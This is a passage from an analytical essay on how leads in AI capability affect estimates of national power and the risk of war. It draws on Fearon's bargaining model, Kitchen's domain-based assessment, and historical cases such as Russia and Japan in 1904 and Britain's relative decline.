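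The Japanese case is the most useful because the older view's prediction failed there. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that this was because America spread computers more widely and trained more software engineers. He also finds statistical support for a link between software education and the adoption of computers across countries.

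Three cases can't rule out other explanations. Japan, for example, also had a financial crash and an ageing population. The outcome Ding studies is long-run economic strength, which differs from prevailing in a particular dispute.

If he is right, though, the traditional indices would be rather less misleading, because the AI advantage that GDP records late would itself arrive late. A six-month lead in model quality would hardly matter over a transition of several decades.

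Ding has argued that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI. He counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. Fierce Network's ranking reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about who turns AI into production. The two measure different things, since Ding counts places that can train engineers and the ranking gives credit for robots and power grids. It will be hard to say who is right until someone collects good data on how much firms and ministries use AI.

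The main reply to Ding is that AI, unlike electricity, may be able to do research. A company could then use its best model to build a better one without waiting for shipyards and hospitals to adopt AI.

Suppose a leader is eight months, or about 9 ECI points, ahead of its rival. It then builds a model good enough to triple the pace of research, so its models improve by 42 points a year instead of 14. The rival reaches the same threshold eight months later, by which time the leader has gained 28 points. Both now improve at the faster pace, so the gap stays at 28 points. An analyst who tracked the lead in months would still see an eight-month lead, although the difference in capability had tripled.

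That calculation favors the leader because it assumes that the rival doesn't copy the leader's methods or steal its models, and that research speeds up as a whole, even though experiments need chips and time. New weapons designs also need factories. The reply is most convincing for work that happens entirely on computers and is easy to check. Mathematics is close to the ideal case, and OpenAI's October results needed no diffusion. Finding flaws in software is similar, but Ding's argument still looks strong for shipbuilding.

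### Kitchen's case against a single total

These disagreements are partly about which activity matters, and Kitchen thinks no single number could settle them. Kitchen calls the use of one total for national power in foreign policy analysis a category mistake, the error of treating something as a kind of thing it isn't. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle illustrated this error with a visitor who sees every college and library in Oxford and then asks where the university is.

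Kitchen argues that power exists only in a relationship and over a particular issue. An aircraft carrier, for example, is of little use in a dispute over banking rules. Different resources also have no common unit. An analyst could still add them up if states could easily convert one into another, or if one issue dominated world politics, but he thinks neither is true.

The point about conversion may apply less to AI, which could be easier to convert than most resources because chips can move between tasks within days, although the things AI helps with still differ. Carroll and Kenkel's results also challenge Kitchen's argument, because their single score, built from national totals, predicted the outcomes of disputes much better than the old ratio did. Kitchen could answer that a minister facing a particular dispute needs something else, and he accepts totals as a baseline for academic theories.

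He proposes assessing power one domain at a time, where a domain is the aspect of another state's behaviour that one wants to affect. For each, he has analysts work through four matters:

1. The causal theory, which links the statistic to the resource and the resource to its effect on others.

2. The nature of advantage. It may depend on rank, on the size of the gap or on distance from the frontier, and the leader may take nearly everything.

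3. The right statistic, such as a total, a share or a figure per person.

4. Whether good data exist, preferably on the resource itself.

Analysts should only then simulate the contest, using methods such as war games, to see whether an advantage on paper changes what the other side does.

### An example from cyber operations

"Cyber" alone is too broad to be a domain under Kitchen's definition. Suppose instead that state A wants to deter state B from blockading a neighbour, by being able to disrupt the computer networks used to supply B's navy.

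The causal theory has three steps. A's model has to find a usable flaw in the networks, A has to keep its access until a crisis, and the prospect of disruption has to change the minds of B's leaders. To use invented numbers, if the chances of these steps are 80%, 50% and 25%, all three succeed 10% of the time. With a weaker model that finds a flaw only 40% of the time, that falls to 5%. The better model doubles A's chances, but they remain poor because of the other two steps.

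A country can't deter a rival with an ability the rival doesn't know about, but if it reveals too much, the rival will look for the flaw that the ability exploits and repair it. A secret lead in AI may therefore help a country to win a conflict more than to prevent one.

Advantage in this domain depends on the flaws that A finds and B misses. Suppose B's networks have 100 flaws, and B's model finds 80, which B repairs. If A's model can find 90 of the original 100, 10 to 20 of those are still open. If B's model could find only 60, 30 to 40 would be open. A's ability is the same in both cases, so a test of A's model alone would not show the difference. B's speed of repair matters just as much, because A can still exploit a flaw that B has found but not yet repaired.

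The right statistic therefore compares A's offence with B's defence. CAISI's cyber tests are a reasonable start, and they put the Chinese model closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. But they cover released models under test conditions. Analysts would also need to know how quickly B's navy repairs its software, how well it can work without its networks, and what access A already has. Governments keep most of this secret, so an honest assessment would give wide ranges.

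Simulation could then test whether the AI gap matters. One team plays A's government and another plays B's, and the organisers run the same crisis several times, telling the players in different runs that A's models are level with B's, six months ahead or a year ahead. If B's team backs down no more often when A is a year ahead than when the two are level, A's lead may be real but gives it little power over this decision. Kitchen values repeated rounds because they can reveal commitment, since a stronger state may win at first and then lose interest while a weaker one persists.

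War games also have weaknesses. Players know that nobody will die, and the organisers' assumptions about AI largely determine what the players can do with it. A game can show how a plan might fail, but a few runs can't establish how likely that is.

Assessment by domain may also suit AI less well than it suits aircraft or banking, because better models could help a state in cyber operations, weapons design, intelligence and diplomacy all at once. Separate studies might each find a modest advantage and miss their combined effect. A government that assesses ten domains separately must still divide one budget among them, so its officials will have to weigh cyber operations against ships, even if they never write the weights down.

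## How a mistaken estimate of the gap affects leaders and rivals

A government that misjudges an AI gap may buy ships when it needs better AI models, or the reverse. If two rivals each misjudge the gap in their own favor, the harm can be much greater, because each may enter a negotiation expecting more than the other will give.

### Disagreement about relative strength

In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Kirkus Reviews summarized his thesis that year as the view that war is a dispute about measurement, and that peace returns once the two sides roughly agree on their relative strength. On this view, the two sides learn through a very destructive war what a reliable index could have shown them beforehand.

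Blainey also rejected the common belief that a balance of power keeps the peace, and found that war was less likely when one side was clearly stronger. This makes sense if disagreement about relative strength is the problem, because a small error can reverse the ranking of two near equals but not of two very unequal states. CINC puts China well ahead of the United States, while GDP at market exchange rates puts the United States well ahead, so each government could find a respectable measure that favours it.

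The book still has readers in government. Someone at the Pentagon urgently recommended it to a Hoover Institution reviewer.

Blainey attributed most disagreements between nations about their relative power to national moods and self-deception. With AI, calm and competent analysts on the two sides may disagree as well.

### Fearon's bargaining model

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, began with the puzzle of why wars happen at all. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some division of what they are fighting over that both would prefer to war.

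Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the war costs them $c_A$ and $c_B$. A can expect $p - c_A$ from fighting, so it will accept any larger share. B can expect $1 - p - c_B$, so it will concede up to $p + c_B$. If both estimate *p* at 0.65 and war costs each of them 0.1, any deal that gives A between 0.55 and 0.75 is better for both than fighting.

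Suppose A and B disagree about A's chance of winning a war. A puts it at 0.8 and B at 0.5. If war would destroy 0.2 of the value in dispute, with each side bearing half the loss, A will accept no less than 0.7 and B will concede no more than 0.6. They therefore can't reach a deal, even though war would leave them with less to divide.

If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two states' estimates of A's chance, a deal is possible only when

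$$p_A - p_B \leq c_A + c_B$$

The disagreement must not exceed the combined cost of war, but here it is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2.

This condition does not depend on A's true chance of winning. Suppose both governments rely on an index that misses AI and put A's chance at 0.5 when it is really 0.8. They can still settle peacefully, but on terms too generous to B. Peace is at risk if A learns what its models can do while B still relies on the index. An index that misses AI may therefore be more dangerous when only one side trusts it than when both do.

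Whether two rivals can reach a deal depends as much on the costs of war as on their estimates of who would win. Fearon measures those costs relative to the value of the prize, so they would be enormous for two nuclear powers disputing a small island, and even a very large disagreement would leave room for a deal. But some of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed fear that AI will lower the political cost of war. If each side's cost fell from 0.1 to 0.02 of the prize's value, a disagreement of only five percentage points would rule out a deal.

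### Why the two sides do not compare notes

Fearon concludes that rational governments with the same information should agree on *p*, the probability that one side would win a war, so they can disagree only if at least one knows something the other doesn't. He allows that real analysts may also disagree because war is too complicated to work out, for instance when they try to predict how a new technology will affect a battle. Both reasons apply to AI, since developers keep their best models to themselves and no two great powers have fought a war with such systems.

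Private information alone doesn't explain a war, because the two sides could share what they know, agree on *p* and avoid the losses of fighting. But each side also wants a good deal, so a weak state gains by exaggerating its strength, and a strong one may gain by hiding its strength until an attack.

A government can run a high risk of war even if it is not overconfident. Suppose A's chance of winning a war against B is 0.7 if B's navy cannot operate without its computer networks and 0.5 if it can. Only B knows which is true, and A thinks it 60% likely that the navy depends on its networks. If war would do each side damage worth 0.1 of the disputed stake, B would concede up to 0.8 of the stake to avoid war if its navy is dependent and up to 0.6 if it isn't.

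A can demand 0.6 and be sure of getting it. If it demands 0.8, it has a 60% chance of getting 0.8 and a 40% chance of a war worth 0.4 to it, which averages 0.64. That is more than 0.6, so a rational A makes the larger demand and accepts a 40% risk of war. Asking B about its navy wouldn't help, because B would give the same reassuring answer either way.

### Four mistakes about an AI lead

Suppose A leads in AI and its true chance of winning a war is 0.6. As before, war subtracts 0.1 from each state's payoff. The table shows what happens if one state's estimate of that chance is off by 0.25 and the other's is correct.

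| Mistake | Least A will accept | Most B will give | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 | Yes |
| A overrates its lead | 0.75 | 0.70 | No |
| A underrates its lead | 0.25 | 0.70 | Yes |
| B overrates A's lead | 0.50 | 0.95 | Yes |
| B underrates A's lead | 0.50 | 0.45 | No |

A leader that overrates its AI will be tempted to make demands that its rival has good reason to refuse. It may also retire soldiers and ships before their replacements work. A leader can overrate its AI even if it has measured the gap between the two countries' models perfectly. According to Kitchen, decision-makers often judge their position correctly but are wrong about what they can do with it, because they underestimate how inventive and determined an opponent will be.

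A leader that underrates its AI could settle for as little as 0.25 when B would have given 0.70, or it might rush to close a gap that doesn't exist. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own force partly in response. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States had been ahead all along. A government that made the same mistake about AI could cut short its safety testing or give its armed forces systems that weren't ready. It might also guard its models too lightly because it didn't realise what they were worth.

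A rival that overrates the leader's AI may concede far more than it needs to. But a frightened government could instead steal the model, build more nuclear weapons or sabotage data centres, so the outcome may be less peaceful than the table suggests.

A rival that underrates the leader's AI will refuse demands that it ought to accept. Russia similarly underrated Japan in 1904. As Fearon recounts, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Tsar did not want a war in Asia, which he saw as an expensive distraction. But he thought Japan would not dare to fight, so he made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria, and Japan attacked and won.

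Japan's hidden advantage was mostly in quality. Japan knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its army, and its intelligence service had clearly identified Russia's weaknesses in the region. A count of soldiers would have shown neither the improvement nor the weaknesses. Japan's advantage resembled an AI lead in this respect, although Japan was not the stronger power overall.

Pruet and colleagues describe how an AI lead could stay hidden until it mattered. Suppose a tempting military move is a trap, but this becomes clear only eight decisions later. If A's planning systems look ten decisions ahead and B's look only six, A can set a trap that B cannot see. B's systems might have performed very well until then, so B would have had no reason to think it was behind.

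### Preventive action

In each of these cases the balance of power stays fixed while the two sides bargain. If B expects A's lead to grow, it may attack even when the two agree exactly on how strong each is. Fearon explains this as a commitment problem. A would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to the promise. B fears having to accept a much worse peace more than it fears invasion.

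Let $p_1$ be A's chance of winning now and $p_2$ its chance from next period onwards, and let $\delta$ be how much the two states value the next period relative to this one. B does better to attack now if

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1 - \delta)^2$$

Suppose the prize yields 1 every year forever, and each year's yield is worth 90% of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. If war costs B a tenth of that and A's chance of winning today is 0.5, B gains by attacking now if it expects A's chance to rise above about 0.57 next year.

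Suppose B expects 0.74. Fighting now is worth 4 to B. If B waits, A can offer at most the entire prize this year. From next year on, A will take 0.84 of it, so waiting is worth only about 2.4 to B.

The speed of the change matters a great deal. If A's chance instead rises by six points a year for four years, it also ends at 0.74, but B never gains by attacking, provided A makes large concessions in the early years. Pruet and colleagues draw a similar contrast. The state that is behind has little reason to attack if AI improves gradually as countries spend more on it, but a much stronger reason if some threshold brings a sudden and decisive advantage.

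B acts on what it expects, which may be wrong. If A's chance will rise only to 0.55 but B expects 0.74, B starts an unnecessary war. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), argue that this danger is greatest when states can build up their strength in secret. If a rival could see the build-up, the threat of attack would usually deter the state from attempting it. A rival that can't see whether a build-up is under way may attack a programme that does not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. An AI programme inside an ordinary-looking data centre would be very hard to rule out.

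Nuclear weapons weaken the case for attacking. If a war would do B more harm than losing everything at stake, B never gains by starting one, however fast A is rising. B risks much less with sabotage and cyberattacks, so they are probably the more likely form of preventive action against an AI lead. They could still escalate into a war that neither side wanted.

A leader that thinks its lead is about to disappear may also be tempted to use the lead, or to hold the rival back, while it still can.

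Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes remove the motive for a preventive attack by giving away part of its new strength. A might sell B advanced chips or let B use A's models. This works only if B can check that A hasn't kept something much better for itself.

### A lead that rivals cannot see

American power after the Cold War suggests a more hopeful view of large gaps. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that a world with one dominant state was both durable and peaceful. In a passage that Monteiro quotes at length in *Unrest Assured*, he reasoned that no other major power could expect to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so none would try. Weaker states would lose less by siding with the leader than by opposing it.

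The passage is about the size of the American lead, but its argument holds only if other states know about the lead. In the 1990s the lead was obvious. *American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002) cites the Soviet collapse, Russia's accelerating decline and Japan's stagnation. Monteiro adds that American military spending was close to half of the world total and that the US Navy outclassed all other ocean-going navies combined. Foreign governments could check both by looking up budgets and counting ships.

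An AI lead is only partly visible to rivals. They can estimate a country's stock of chips, test the models its companies release, and assume that its unreleased models are at least as good. This gives them a minimum estimate of the lead but no maximum. An optimistic rival will assume that the true lead is close to the minimum and challenge a leader it would have left alone if it had known more. A pessimistic rival may prepare for an advantage the leader doesn't have.

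Even a visible lead prevents only some kinds of war. Monteiro found that the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended. Those 22 years made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. Most of its opponents were much weaker and can't have had much doubt about it.

Monteiro accepts that a unipolar world has no great-power wars, but this is true by definition, because such a world has only one great power. If Lind is right that there are now two superpowers, the American experience of the 1990s is a weak guide to how rivals would respond to an AI lead today.

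### The problem of proving a capability

Hidden strength can be dangerous, but a leader can do little to convince rivals of it with words alone, because a weak state would say the same things. In July 1914, as Fearon recounts, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The warnings had little effect, as the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect some bluster from St Petersburg.

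Evidence would convince a rival better than words, but revealing it can destroy the advantage. In 1904, Japan could have persuaded the Russians of its strength only by explaining how it planned to beat them, and the plan might then have failed.

Submarines show how hard it could be to choose between hiding an advantage and proving it. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on missile submarines that an enemy can't find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. Suppose this lets A track B's submarines. If A says nothing, B will keep bargaining as if its nuclear deterrent were safe. If A proves its ability by publishing the submarines' positions, B will change its patrols and look for the weakness that gave them away. In a crisis, B might also conclude that it must use its missiles before it loses them.

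Even a major discovery can be kept secret. Pruet and colleagues point out that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography and kept it to itself for years, without the rest of the world noticing, before anyone described it in public.

A state can make its claims more believable by doing something that a weaker state would find too expensive or too risky. The usual examples in Fearon are building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances. Building a vast data centre is the obvious equivalent for AI. It proves that a country has money and chips, but reveals little about how good its models are.

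Mathematics may offer a better way to demonstrate a model's ability. Anyone can check a proof of a famous theorem, and the proof doesn't reveal how to build the model that found it. OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 therefore gave foreign governments evidence of what an unreleased model could do, but not of whether it could plan a military campaign or break into a network. A published attack on a digital signature scheme, like the one on HAWK, is closer to military use, but once it is published, everyone knows to stop relying on the scheme.

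Governments could also share numbers that don't reveal any particular capability. Pruet and colleagues propose National Inference Compute, which would measure how much model output of a given quality a country can sustain, and Compute Mobilization Latency, which would measure how long a country would take to redirect its chips to national purposes. If A could show that it needs three days and B needs three months, B would learn that A could mobilize much faster in a crisis, without learning what A's models can do. Someone would still have to verify the figures.

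The last way to prove a capability is to use it. Fearon observes that a rising state may even seek a war to show others that it is stronger than they think. A state with a hidden AI lead might prefer a limited demonstration, such as switching off part of a rival's power grid for an hour. The rival would then know that the leading state had been inside its networks, but it might respond as if to an attack, and it would certainly start looking for how the intruder got in.

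### Misleading indicators in the past

In 1977, Ray Cline, a former head of analysis at the CIA, published a new edition of his power index that rated the Soviet Union about twice as powerful as the United States. The Soviet economy never reached half the size of the American one, by Lind's figures, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

Cline's formula made such a result easy to reach because it multiplied a country's material strength by scores for strategy and national will. If two countries each have 50 points of material strength, and an analyst gives one 0.7 for strategy and will and the other 1.4, their totals are 35 and 70. The whole difference comes from the analyst's judgement, and in 1977, two years after the fall of Saigon, an American could easily have judged his own country harshly.

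The example shows the risk of trying to repair an index by adding a score for the quality of a country's AI. A score based on judgment can capture things that a count of steel misses, but it can also reflect a passing mood. It is hard to say how much Cline's index influenced policy, since many people in Washington were alarmed about Soviet strength for other reasons.

Britain's experience at the start of the twentieth century shows how a leading state can misjudge its own power even without an index. In *The Weary Titan* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg studied how British officials assessed their country's relative strength in the economy, public finance, the navy and the army between 1895 and 1905. In each area, officials and politicians relied on a few familiar indicators, and no part of the government was responsible for combining the four assessments.

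The navy judged its strength by the two-power standard, under which Britain aimed to have as many battleships as the next two naval powers combined. This rule was sensible when those powers were France and Russia. But as the United States and Japan built modern fleets far from Europe, Britain could no longer dominate every ocean at once, and a comparison with two European navies did not show this. In the economic debate, defenders of free trade pointed to the growth of total trade, while their opponents worried about particular industries that were losing ground to Germany and America.

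Britain adapted by giving up trying to match the United States in American waters and by making an alliance with Japan in 1902. Friedberg criticizes it for adapting piecemeal, without an overall view of how its position had changed. A government today could make the same mistake if separate ministries tracked chips, ships and GDP.

### Whether leaders use such measures

Surely no president decides on war by looking up a CINC score, so a sceptic could argue that none of this matters much. Russia's error in 1904 came from poor intelligence and contempt for the Japanese, and a better formula might not have corrected it.

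Governments do use indices for long-range forecasts. The US National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-term assessments for American policymakers, used one in *Global Trends 2030* (2012), which projected that by 2030 Asia would surpass North America and Europe combined in global power, based on GDP, population, military spending and investment in technology. The technology component would count some AI spending, but it couldn't distinguish a good model from a bad one. Forecasts like this shape officials' expectations about future power, and those expectations drive preventive wars, though the forecasts themselves don't start or prevent them.

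Simple numbers can also influence decisions without being combined into an index. Kitchen gives the example of Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, whose department used counts of enemy dead as a main measure of progress. He compares such measures to a fitness tracker, which can lead its owner to care about steps and forget about health. A government that watched a dashboard of AI indicators might similarly try to improve its score, for example by buying chips that its armed forces had no use for.

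Net assessment is government's main alternative to power indices. Its practitioners compare how two sides would fare in a particular contest, with attention to organisation, doctrine and long-term trends. Kitchen says they are sceptical of data-driven methods and unwilling to produce any single measure of national power. They prefer many separate studies that try to diagnose a competition and how it might change.

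The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment did this work from 1973, mostly under Andrew Marshall. In the 1970s Marshall argued that the CIA overestimated the Soviet economy and therefore underestimated the burden of military spending on it. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of that burden. Marshall's question was similar to the one Beckley later asked about what a state has left after its costs, but Marshall reached it without a formula.

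In March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it in line with the administration's priorities. At the time, the American lead in AI was becoming one of the harder things for the Pentagon to assess.

Even a careful net assessment of AI could be as wrong as an index if the analysts have never seen the best models. They need to know what the models can do, and Segal observes that this knowledge is held mainly by the companies that build them. He warns that governments may be unprepared for a dramatic breakthrough, or unaware of weaknesses throughout their own systems.

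### Recent warnings about AI

Experienced officials admit that they don't know how to judge AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Pruet and colleagues that "the problem is massive uncertainty". He said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another expert thought officials had enough information but did not believe it at a gut level, a problem more data would not solve.

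Pruet and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about AI has led governments to put off costly changes, and that this may have produced a period of "false stability". This fits the bargaining model well. Two rivals that both assume nothing has changed will agree about their relative strength and can keep making deals as before, until one of them finds out it was wrong. However, Pruet and colleagues interviewed mostly American officials and scientists, and they work for a company that wants governments to take AI seriously.

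Better information could therefore make matters worse if only one side gets it. Pruet and colleagues note that a state that understands the competition poorly may attack out of fear or miss a threat, but a good understanding can also encourage a state to take aggressive risks because it is confident that it will win. In the example of the prize, A and B could make a deal while both put A's chance at 0.5. If A then learns that its chance is really 0.8, they can reach a deal again only if B can learn this too.
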